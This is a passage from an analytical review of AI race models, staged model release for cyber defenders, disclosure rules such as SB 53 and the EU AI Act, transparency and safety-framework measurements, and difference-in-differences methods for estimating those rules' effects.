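Gan took the assumed 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing developers would choose to spend 50%. The resulting 69 months depends on those inputs. The common rule stretches a 9-month racing takeoff to 63 months and a 36-month one to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common share is 0.72%, or about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates. A common rule that could delay arrival by no more than 12 months would give a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe. The model also leaves out what developers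 earn from customers along the way.

Developers slow to the same pace without a common rule if each one publishes every capability finding immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they no longer race for the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone's models, so each takes full account of the danger it adds. Gan notes that publication delays, private research and foreign rivals who read the findings would all weaken this result.

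Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires anything close to this, since both let developers keep their research methods secret. So if developers' pace does not change under SB 53, that will not be evidence against Gan's result. *The IAEA Solution* models a narrower bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, this bargain prevents a race only for certain sizes of the gap between the two.

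Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule in Gan's model. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. When one of three similar developers slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly three, so the model gives no firm prediction of whether a rule that binds only some developers would slow the others or speed them up.

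A duty to do more safety work could make developers race harder. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the model then allows. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower risk without slowing the race. A study that measured only safety spending would not detect the faster research.

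### Giving defenders a head start

A staged release can change who benefits from a model, even if development continues at the same pace. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a developer, a defender who patches software flaws and an attacker who exploits them. The developer moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it.

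The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker's probability is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attack takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to prepare. The defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, so if both get the model on the same day, the attacker is usually ready first. An attacker still using the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, which gives the defender time to ship.

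The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week it holds the model back. The best delay for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

That figure depends heavily on the study's assumptions. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one. The probabilities are estimates from GPT-5.1 playing five expert personas. With one contested flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks. The general case for a head start is more robust. Some window beat both immediate release and withholding the model in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which pair of models they compared.

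The game has only one developer, and the paper leaves competition between developers to future work, but the game's cost of delay suggests what competition would do. A rival about to release a similar model raises that cost, which shortens the best window. If the rival's model is openly available, the attacker can use it, and holding back the first model protects nobody. Competition should therefore shorten voluntary staged releases, while a release rule that bound every developer could lengthen them. The US executive order's review lasts at most 30 days, much less than either window in the game, and a review protects software only if defenders get the model during it.

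### Delaying release without slowing development

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and planned to approve its customers one by one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who objects that such a policy limits how fast developers can release models but not how fast they can train them. Curran expects the gap between internal and public models to keep widening. Mowshowitz agrees that development would continue on the same schedule but expects public models to lag by a fixed amount.

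Arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's view. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days and a new rule delays each release by 30 days. The first release interval under the rule is 90 days, and later intervals return to 60. The public stays 30 days further behind than it would be without the rule. The gap grows only if reviews get longer or developers make more progress in the same 30 days.

An analyst who averaged release intervals over a year could mistake one long interval between releases for a lasting slowdown. Development might still slow if a long delay postponed the revenue that pays for training, but it could also speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer wait before deployment gives a firm more time to race unobserved, which makes pacing harder to sustain unless the firm reveals its internal progress.

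Developers not covered by the rule could benefit when it delays their competitors' releases. Mowshowitz estimated in June that Chinese models were about nine months behind American ones, so a two-month delay to American releases would reduce the lead in public models to about seven months. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of review would add almost no delay, because developers need that time for other preparations anyway.

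Critics also argue that the review favours the largest American companies. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the government finished its framework for the executive order's review on 1 August and previewed it to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Knowing the criteria lets a company prepare its tests before the review starts, which may save it from having to repeat them.

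But the review covers only powerful models, which few small developers make, so most of its delays may fall on large companies. If the government published waiting times, the claim would be easy to test by checking whether small developers wait longer than large ones for approval of similar models.

### Choosing a prediction

Disclosure can change how long developers test even when its average effect is zero. Suppose it leads two closely matched developers to cut their testing by 20 days each and two distant ones to add 20 days each. These changes average to zero. An analyst testing the information models should therefore decide which developers count as close before looking at the data, and predict shorter testing for them and longer testing for the rest.

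The table lists what each mechanism predicts. Most of the models assume that a rule covers everyone, so the last column is mostly inferred from their logic. Some of the outcomes, such as testing time and the research share of computing power, are hard to observe from outside.

| Mechanism | Source | Observable outcome | Predicted direction | Expected reaction of uncovered rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
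| Disclosure shows that rivals are close | Armstrong and colleagues | Testing time before release | Shorter, if small leads are decisive | Also test less |
| Disclosure shows that rivals are far apart | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Testing time before release | Longer | Test more, unless very hostile to the leader |
| Rivals can see internal progress | Fudenberg and Koh | Pace of capability growth | Slower at middling risk, otherwise unchanged | Keep racing if their own progress stays hidden |
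| Disclosure reveals a shift to internal use | Charnock and colleagues | Computing power spent on internal research | Higher | Speed up their own research |
| Every developer publishes all its findings | Gan | Research share of computing power | Lower | Use the findings while keeping their own private |
| A rule limits research by some developers | Gan | Research share of computing power | Lower among covered developers | Slow partly, or speed up if the prize is small |
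| A rule requires safety work but sets no speed limit | Gan | Research share of computing power | Higher | No clear prediction |
| Defenders get a model first | Landolt and colleagues | Length of limited access; frequency of attacks | Longer access period under a rule; fewer attacks | May release a similar model and end the head start |
| Review delays release but not training | Mowshowitz | Release interval; gap between internal and public models | One longer interval, then normal ones; wider gap | Catch up in public models |
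| Only large companies know the review criteria | Stan | Waiting time for approval | Longer for small developers | May avoid building models that need review |

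## Measuring disclosure and competitive behaviour

Anyone can look up a developer's model release dates, its prices and the commitments in its safety framework, but outsiders rarely know when training finished or how long testing took. This is a problem because the predictions of several theories are about testing. The table lists six outcomes an analyst could use.

| Outcome | Source | Who can observe it | Likely error |
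|---|---|---|---|
| Release interval | Company announcements; archives of model data | Anyone | Analysts differ on which models and which dates count |
| Time from finished training to release | Internal training records | The developer | Training may have no single end date |
| Days of pre-release testing | Internal logs; outside testers' records | The developer and its testers | Testing overlaps with training; days do not measure effort |
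| Delay of safety reports | Dates of the release and of the first report | Anyone who saves the pages | Models without a report drop out of the average |
| Prices | Price lists; customers' bills | Anyone for list prices; customers for discounts | One model name can cover different products |
| Changes to safety commitments | Successive versions of a framework | Anyone, if old versions survive | Readers disagree about what changed; conduct may not follow the text |

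### Release dates

Deciding what counts as a release is harder than dating one, which is usually easy because developers announce their major models. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical paper on release timing, separates cheap, reversible patches from costlier changes that a company can't easily undo. An analyst who counts both will find short intervals between releases and may miss a delay that affects only the larger ones.

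The measured intervals between releases also depend on which product lines an analyst counts. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Fable 5 in June and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). An analyst would find two intervals in those 33 days by counting every Claude model, but none by counting only the Opus line.

A model can also have several release dates. *Think Fast* dates GPT-2 to February 2019, but OpenAI did not publish the full version until November. Fable 5 went on sale in June, left the market under the government's directive and returned on 1 July. A rule that requires staged release might leave the first date unchanged but delay public release, so an analyst should record both dates.

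*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share prices, includes a calendar of 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. One model's date comes from a research paper and another's from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service. An error of a day or two hardly matters when intervals last two or three months. The small number of releases, fewer than six per developer on average, is a bigger limitation.

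Benchmark records provide more data, but they measure something slightly different, the time between releases that beat a developer's own previous best score. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's archive of test scores for eight developers from 2023 to 2026 and averaged these gaps for each developer and benchmark. The typical gap was 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the skill tested. The median by developer was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta.

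These gaps measure the time between improvements on a benchmark, not the time between releases. If a new model fails to beat its predecessor on a benchmark, its release isn't counted there and the gap looks longer. A model that sets a new best on ten benchmarks counts ten times, so OpenAI's 127 improvements are not 127 independent observations. Meta appears on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks, so its long gap partly reflects thin data.

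Dave and colleagues needed the estimate to decide how often to publish private benchmark scores in a simulation of the AI market. They pooled all the years, so their figures can't show whether the pace changed when SB 53 took effect. An analyst could split the data in Epoch's archive at January 2026, but would have only a few releases per developer after that date.

### Training and testing time

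Release dates mislead when a rule delays releases without slowing development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) measures a company's rate of progress from two successive models:

rate = (capability of new model − capability of old model) / (date of new model − date of old model)

The paper treats the date training ends as ideal and uses the release date as a substitute. If each new model is 3 points better than the last, and a 30-day review lengthens one interval between releases from 60 to 90 days, the rate of improvement calculated from release dates falls from 0.05 to 0.033 points a day for that interval, even though development has not slowed.

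Outsiders can rarely use the better date. According to Wan and Klyman's 2025 scores, none of the four developers that SB 53 most clearly covers disclosed how long its flagship model's final training run took, although IBM, Writer and DeepSeek did.

A developer may have no single date for the end of training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which evaluations may start at the end of pre-training, at the end of post-training (the later refinement of the model), or on several candidate versions. An analyst who counts only the days between the end of training and release would miss any testing done earlier.

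The number of days is also a poor measure of effort. Ten people testing for 20 days do 200 person-days of work, while two people testing for 40 days do 80. If a disclosure rule led a developer to hire more testers and finish sooner, the number of days would fall even though the developer did more testing. Outside testers could supply better records, but only five of the 13 companies that Wan and Klyman scored named the parties they contract to evaluate risk. Google, Meta and xAI were among the eight that did not.

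### Safety reports and prices

Anyone can observe how long after a model's release its safety report appears. In the 2025 scores, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results with the model.

A model with no report has no delay to measure, and leaving it out distorts the average delay. Suppose that before a rule, three of a developer's five models have reports, which appear 0, 10 and 20 days after release, an average delay of 10 days. After the rule, five new models all have reports, at 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 days, and the average rises to 26 days even though the developer discloses more. The share of models with a report within 60 days correctly shows the increase in disclosure, rising from 60% to 100%.

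For a developer covered by SB 53, a delay of zero shows only that it met the law's deadline, not how carefully it tested.

Prices are public too, apart from the discounts that large customers negotiate. But list prices are usually per token (a fragment of a word), and the number of tokens a model uses on a task varies. If a new model has the same list price but needs twice as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. A developer may also answer a request with a different model from the one the customer chose. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* notes that Anthropic could send Fable 5 requests that triggered a safeguard to Opus 4.8 instead. An analyst who wants to know whether a rule weakened price competition should therefore track the cost of a fixed set of tasks.

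### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-4, that people adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its flagship model. The items cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score each item separately, and the company can then contest the result. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

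The rise in 2024 coincided with a change in how the data were collected. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44.

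Companies did publish new information, but they did so because researchers had asked for it. An analyst studying a law passed in the same months could easily have attributed the disclosures to that law.

Scores can also rise because a company has less to disclose. The score for human data work rose from 17% to 50% in 2024, largely because more companies used no outside workers to produce training data. Among the 11 companies that did use outside workers, the score was 36%.

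Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) changed the indicators, companies and data collection for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, derived 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. They scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time and dropped five developers that were in the 2024 edition. They again asked companies for reports, but only 30% of those contacted agreed, down from 74%. The researchers compiled the other six reports themselves.

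Nine companies have scores in both years:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
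| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The Index's published average fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the nine developers scored in both years fell by only 6.1. The other 11 points came from changes in which developers were scored. The five that left the Index had averaged 62.6 in 2024, and the four that joined averaged 21.5 in 2025.

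Data collection may explain part of the remaining fall. All nine companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers prepared Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Among the seven that prepared their own in both years, the average fell 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. The new method did not necessarily cause the rest of the fall, because Mistral alone accounts for 4.1 of the 6.1 points and it did become more closed. Its flagship model had open weights in 2024 but not in 2025.

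The averages also obscure large differences between companies. The median change was −6 points for both the nine companies and the seven. Large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses elsewhere.

Neither comparison removes the effect of the new indicators, which were often harder to satisfy. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in post-training. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points. No one can tell from the total scores how much of the 6.1-point or 1.9-point fall came from the harder indicators.

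Some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. An analyst could find out how common this was by comparing scores on the nine unchanged indicators, since the Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes every score in an online repository. For all nine companies, this would give 81 pairs of scores. Wan and Klyman give examples from these indicators but no average. The nine indicators also cover only a small part of what companies could disclose.

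Companies may also get better at the test. Wan and Klyman observe that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format of examples the researchers had supplied. IBM did publish the information, but a company that disclosed as much in its own format might have scored lower.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. The 2025 edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, and companies finished responding to their scores that September. All three editions therefore describe disclosure before SB 53 took effect. They can serve as a baseline for studying the law only if the next edition keeps enough of the same indicators.

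### Tracking safety commitments

A transparency score records whether a company publishes a safety framework but not whether the company later weakens it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the contents of frameworks at one moment, so it has the same limitation. Zhu instead tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers.

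Zhu counts any statement that commits a developer to a practice, from "must" to "may". A change to one is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu then asks what someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn. If the account identifies the change and its direction, the company announced it. If the account names only the general kind of commitment, the company partly announced it. If the account omits even that, the change is silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

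strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them, so it has no rate.

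Developers weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a less prominent document, in 230 (75%) of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

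The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, a third of them in one Meta revision. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new commitment may matter more or less than an old one. Companies were more open about strengthenings, 52% of which were silent by the strict standard, compared with 70% of weakenings.

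The figures also depend on coding by AI models. A Claude model coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed its work, and Claude models did all the checks. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude and is also one of the seven developers, so having outside people code the changes would be a useful test.

In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether the company had announced a change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial, a distinction that affects the strict rate. The two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% in the sample, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes.

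The lenient rate was less stable during the study. When Zhu rechecked disputed codes, 84 of the 392 changes moved from silent to partly announced, which shifted the rate by about 21 percentage points.

Anyone who repeats this work needs to save the documents as they are published. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label. Two of the changes were material, and an analyst who relied on version labels would have missed both.

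### When a rule changes the record

A disclosure rule makes developers record more, so it also changes many of the measures that an analyst would use to judge it. For any kind of event:

number recorded = number that happened × share recorded

Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in the year before a rule takes effect and reports a quarter of them, or 10. The rule then cuts incidents to 30 and raises the share reported to 80%, which gives 24 reports. Reports more than double while incidents fall by a quarter. Comparing covered developers with uncovered ones doesn't fix this, because the rule raises the share reported only among covered developers.

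This problem will arise in the next edition of the Transparency Index. Wan and Klyman matched the 2025 indicators on training data to the EU's official template for training-data summaries, and they expect the EU duty to raise scores from 2026. A company that fills in the template will earn points even if it collects and uses data as before. The Index would correctly record more disclosure, but an analyst could not infer any change in conduct from the higher score.

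Paperwork alone could also change Zhu's measures. To satisfy SB 53's duty to justify changes, a developer could write one general sentence about each kind of commitment it changed, without saying what the changes were. If every company in Zhu's data had done this, all the silent changes would have become partly announced. The lenient rate would have fallen from 30% to zero, but the strict rate would have stayed at 64% and the share of weakenings at 75%. An analyst who reported only the lenient rate would have concluded that the law was very effective.

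The text of a commitment is only indirect evidence of a developer's conduct. A developer that fears penalties under SB 53 might weaken its promise to test every model but continue to test them all. A study of frameworks would then record a decline in safety commitments even though testing had not changed.

Gaps in the record can also mislead. *Real Option AI* predicts that companies publish less just before a major release, but does not test this. If the prediction is right, a month with few publications after a rule takes effect may only mean that a major release is coming.

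Analysts can avoid these errors by using outcomes that a third party collects in the same way before and after the rule, for both covered and uncovered developers. A good example is the date when customers could first use a model. The dates must still all come from the same source. If an analyst took them from news coverage for 2025 and from SB 53 reports for 2026, any difference between the two sources would look like an effect of the law.

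Some of the difference in companies' total scores on the Index probably reflects who answered the researchers' questions. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that did not averaged 25. The gap was proportionally much smaller on six indicators that anyone can check, such as open weights and a public change log, where the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. However, these six indicators also cover different subjects from the rest.

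Testing time is not publicly recorded. Outside testers could create a record by logging, on the same form for every developer, when they got access to a model and when they finished testing it. They would have to start before a rule takes effect, because an analyst can't reconstruct earlier dates from reports that developers began writing only because the rule required them.

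## Comparing developers covered by a rule with developers that are not

To measure a rule's effect on an outcome, an analyst has to estimate how the outcome would have changed among covered developers without the rule. Difference-in-differences uses the change among uncovered developers as that estimate and subtracts it from the change among covered ones. The two groups can differ from the start, as long as their outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

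The following numbers are invented, and later examples in this section build on them:

| Average release interval, in days (invented) | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| Uncovered developers | 150 | 140 | −10 |

The estimate is −20 − (−10) = −10. If the method's assumptions hold, the rule made covered developers release models 10 days sooner.

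### Deriving the estimate

The average effect on the covered is their average Y(1) minus their average Y(0) once the rule is in force. Their average Y(1) is the 100 days in the table, but the analyst has to construct their average Y(0). Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the assumptions this takes:

- Parallel trends: without the rule, the average interval would have changed by the same number of days in both groups.
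- No anticipation: the rule had no effect on covered developers before it began, so their Y(0) before the rule is the observed 120 days.
- No spillovers: the rule never affected uncovered developers, so their Y(0) is the observed 150 days before and 140 after.

Together these give

covered Y(0) after = 120 + (140 − 150) = 110

and the effect is 100 − 110 = −10 days.

The 30-day gap between the groups before the rule does not bias the estimate, because it cancels out. The parallel trends assumption fails only if something other than the rule changes one group's pace more than the other's, such as a chip shortage that slows small companies the most.

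Whether the assumption holds also depends on the units. Roth and colleagues warn that trends parallel in days will generally not be parallel in percentages. Intervals for uncovered developers fell by 6.7%. The same percentage fall would have taken covered developers from 120 days to 112, which would make the estimated effect −12 days instead of −10. An analyst should choose the units before seeing which gives the larger effect.

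The parallel trends assumption is least plausible when a government picks developers because of what they have just done. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) models a training programme that enrols workers whose earnings are temporarily low. Their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, so a comparison with other workers makes the training look more effective than it was. Similarly, suppose a developer that usually takes 120 days between models releases one after only 90, and a government responds by placing it under a new rule. If its next interval would have returned to 120 days anyway, a comparison with developers not covered by the rule wrongly attributes a 30-day delay to the rule.

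### When covered developers act early

If covered developers react before the rule begins, the "before" average already contains part of its effect. Fenaroli shows how to correct for this:

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − trend violation

The anticipation effect is the change that the coming rule caused in covered developers' outcomes during the last interval before the rule began. The trend violation is the difference there would have been between the two groups' changes without the rule.

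Suppose covered developers rushed to release models before the rule took effect, shortening their last interval before the rule from 130 days to 120, and trends were otherwise parallel. The true effect is then −10 + (−10) = −20 days, twice the estimate. If the rule had had no effect once in force, the estimate would have been +10 days, because a return to the normal pace would have looked like a delay.

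Fenaroli applies the formula to prescription drug coverage under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The government announced the coverage two years before it began, which gave people a reason to delay buying medicines. Low spending just before the start makes the rise afterwards look larger than the coverage's true effect.

An analyst can avoid this problem by ending the "before" period earlier. For SB 53, it could end in June 2025, the month before the bill gained its disclosure duties. But parallel trends must then hold from June 2025 until well into 2026, and the technology changed a great deal in that time. June may not be early enough, because developers already expected some kind of law. Fenaroli's other application, a reform of school funding in New York City, has the same difficulty, because the reform followed long litigation and there was no single date on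 which people learned of it.

Evaluators cannot tell from the data alone whether developers acted early. Fenaroli shows that two explanations fit the same figures equally well: developers rushed to act before the rule took effect, or the covered and uncovered groups were diverging for unrelated reasons.

### When uncovered developers react

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out what the method estimates when a policy also affects the comparison group:

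estimate = effect on covered developers − effect on uncovered developers

In the invented example, suppose that uncovered developers reacted to the rule by speeding up to keep pace with covered rivals, and that this accounts for 8 of the 10 days by which their intervals fell. Without the rule, uncovered intervals would have fallen by only 2 days, and covered intervals would also have fallen by 2 days, from 120 to 118. The true effect on covered developers is therefore 100 − 118 = −18 days, but the method's estimate is −18 − (−8) = −10 days.

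The estimate is too small here because covered and uncovered developers reacted in the same direction. If the uncovered developers had reacted more strongly, the estimate would have had the wrong sign.

*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that covered developers also react to one another, which complicates the meaning of the effect even when the analyst cares only about covered developers. Of the 18 days, perhaps 12 come from a developer's own duties and 6 from its reaction to covered rivals. A legislature deciding whether to keep the rule needs the full 18, because repeal would remove both parts. If it is considering exempting one developer, it needs to know what that developer would do while its rivals stayed covered. Butts shows that this is harder to estimate because it requires uncovered developers that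 are as exposed to covered rivals as the covered developers are.

### Possible comparison groups

The developers most similar to those covered by a rule are usually their closest competitors, so they are also the most likely to react to it. Butts describes the same problem in research on Empowerment Zones, poor US neighbourhoods where the government offers incentives to businesses. One study compared the zones with places, mostly far away, that had qualified for the programme but not been chosen, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. If the benefits spread beyond the zones, both studies could have correctly measured the differences between the places they compared.

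Chinese developers are the most distant comparison, but some of them may be covered. Alibaba easily passes SB 53's revenue test, so to treat it as uncovered, an analyst would have to establish that it has not trained a model above the compute threshold, or that the law does not reach it. Any Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU also has duties under the AI Act. Parallel trends are doubtful because Chinese release intervals depend on factors that hardly affect American ones, especially US export controls on chips. Spillovers are also possible, since a Chinese developer that times its launches around American ones will change its dates if SB 53 changes theirs.

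Chinese developers also provide few independent observations. Wan and Klyman report that Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same score on 88 of 100 indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. If the two companies' release decisions are as similar as their disclosure decisions, using both is little better than using one.

Smaller American developers are subject to the same courts as the covered developers and rely on the same chip suppliers and investors. Their trends can still differ, because a start-up with one main model may release faster after raising money and slow down when it runs short. Their exposure to the rule through competition also varies. A company that makes only image generators competes little with a developer of chatbots, while one that sells language models to businesses competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

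A growing company may also start following SB 53 before its revenue reaches $500 million. Fenaroli's formula assumes that companies in the comparison group behave as if they will never be covered. If small companies prepare early, the comparison understates any effect they share with covered companies.

A covered company's own uncovered products are the closest comparison. SB 53 requires a report for a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not for the same company's smaller models. Large and small models share managers, budgets and computing power, so a funding round or a change of strategy affects both. But this also guarantees spillovers. If the rule delays a large model, the company can move idle engineers to a small one, and any small model that is a compressed version of the large one will also be late.

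Adding an uncovered company does not remove spillover between the covered company's large and small models. A triple difference takes the change in the gap between large and small models at the covered company and subtracts the corresponding change at an uncovered company. This removes any trend that affects large models everywhere. But the rule causes engineers to move between projects only at the covered company, so the subtraction leaves that spillover in the estimate. *Three's a crowd* (2026) describes an equivalent case, in which a policy for poorer people in one country also affects richer people there, while nothing similar happens in the comparison country.

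When no single comparison group is convincing, two imperfect ones can set limits on the estimated effect. Roth and colleagues describe a method that assumes the covered group's trend without the rule would have been between the trends of two comparison groups. Suppose intervals fell by 20 days for covered developers, 14 for Chinese developers and 6 for small American developers. Under this assumption, the rule shortened intervals by 6 to 14 days. The analyst needs a reason, independent of the result, to believe the assumption. If both comparison groups reacted to the rule, both limits are wrong.

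### Developers outside the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice seems to provide a comparison group, since some developers signed it and others did not. Wan and Klyman counted eight signatories among the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, including xAI, which signed only part of it. The other five were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney. The signatories averaged 45.0 points and the others 33.8, a gap of 11.2.

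Wan and Klyman believe the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, so the 11.2-point gap between signatories and non-signatories can't show what signing does. It only describes the kind of companies that chose to sign, and it depends heavily on how individual companies are treated. The gap falls to 4.1 points without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, and rises to 18.9 if xAI is counted as a non-signatory.

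Difference-in-differences would remove the gap if it were constant, but it was not. Among the nine companies that also have scores from 2024, the average for the seven future signatories fell by 2.4 points between the two editions, while the average for the two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Meta, fell by 19.0. Applied to those two editions, the method would have shown the Code raising scores by 16.6 points before it had any effect. Meta's fall of 29 points accounts for much of this, since one unusual company can strongly affect the average of a group of two. The new indicators in 2025 may also have been harder for some companies than for others.

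Companies chose whether to sign, so a signatory's later disclosures may be ones it would have made anyway. Random assignment would have prevented this problem, because companies that were becoming more open would have been equally likely to end up in either group.

Analysts often try to correct for this by comparing only companies of the same kind. Roth and colleagues note that this works only if each kind of covered company has an uncovered counterpart, and here there are almost none. Wan and Klyman classify four of the companies as selling their models mainly to other businesses, and of those only AI21 Labs did not sign. The only non-signatories based in the United States are Meta and Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

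Comparing release intervals between these groups is also problematic because Meta competes with Google and OpenAI for the same users. If the Code changes the timing of Google's and OpenAI's releases, Meta is likely to react.

### Sorting developers by exposure

One remedy for spillovers is to separate the uncovered developers that compete with covered ones (the exposed developers) from those that do not, and to use only the unexposed developers as the comparison group. Butts shows that this gives the full effect on covered developers if the analyst has identified every exposed developer and trends are parallel for the rest. The analyst does not have to know how the exposed developers react. Comparing exposed with unexposed developers gives an estimate of the spillover.

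Suppose the invented example has five uncovered developers. Four compete with covered rivals, and their intervals fell by an average of 12 days. The fifth does not, and its interval fell by 2 days. The average fall for all five is 10 days, as before. If only the fifth is used for comparison, the estimated effect on covered developers is −20 − (−2) = −18 days, which equals the true effect. The average spillover on the other four is −12 − (−2) = −10 days.

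However, the estimate now depends on one company. If a failed training run delays that company's next launch by 15 days, the estimate moves from −18 to −33. The same delay would have moved the original estimate, which uses all five developers, only from −10 to −13.

Deciding who is exposed is also difficult. Butts had geography in mind, where an analyst can draw a circle around each treated place and assume that the treatment has no effect outside it. The approach also works with economic distance, such as the share of customers that two developers have in common. Wrongly classing a developer as unexposed brings some of the spillover back into the estimate. A wider circle avoids this but leaves fewer developers for comparison, and they are less similar to the treated ones. If a faster release by OpenAI puts pressure on every developer in the world, there is no unexposed group and the method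 fails.

An analyst could start from Wan and Klyman's classification, which sorts companies by whether they offer a mobile app to consumers, a programming interface to businesses, or both. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are probably exposed because they offer both, like Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four developers that SB 53 most clearly covers. Midjourney, which offers an image generator, is probably the least exposed company in the Index, but it is a poor guide to how often a chatbot developer would release new models.

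### Treating the industry as one unit

Researchers who study vaccines or school programmes often compare whole communities to avoid spillovers between individuals. A vaccinated child may protect classmates but is unlikely to protect children in a distant town. Researchers who study AI developers can similarly treat the whole industry as a single unit and estimate the rule's effect on all developers together. The estimate then includes rivals' reactions to one another, and this total effect may be what a legislature cares about.

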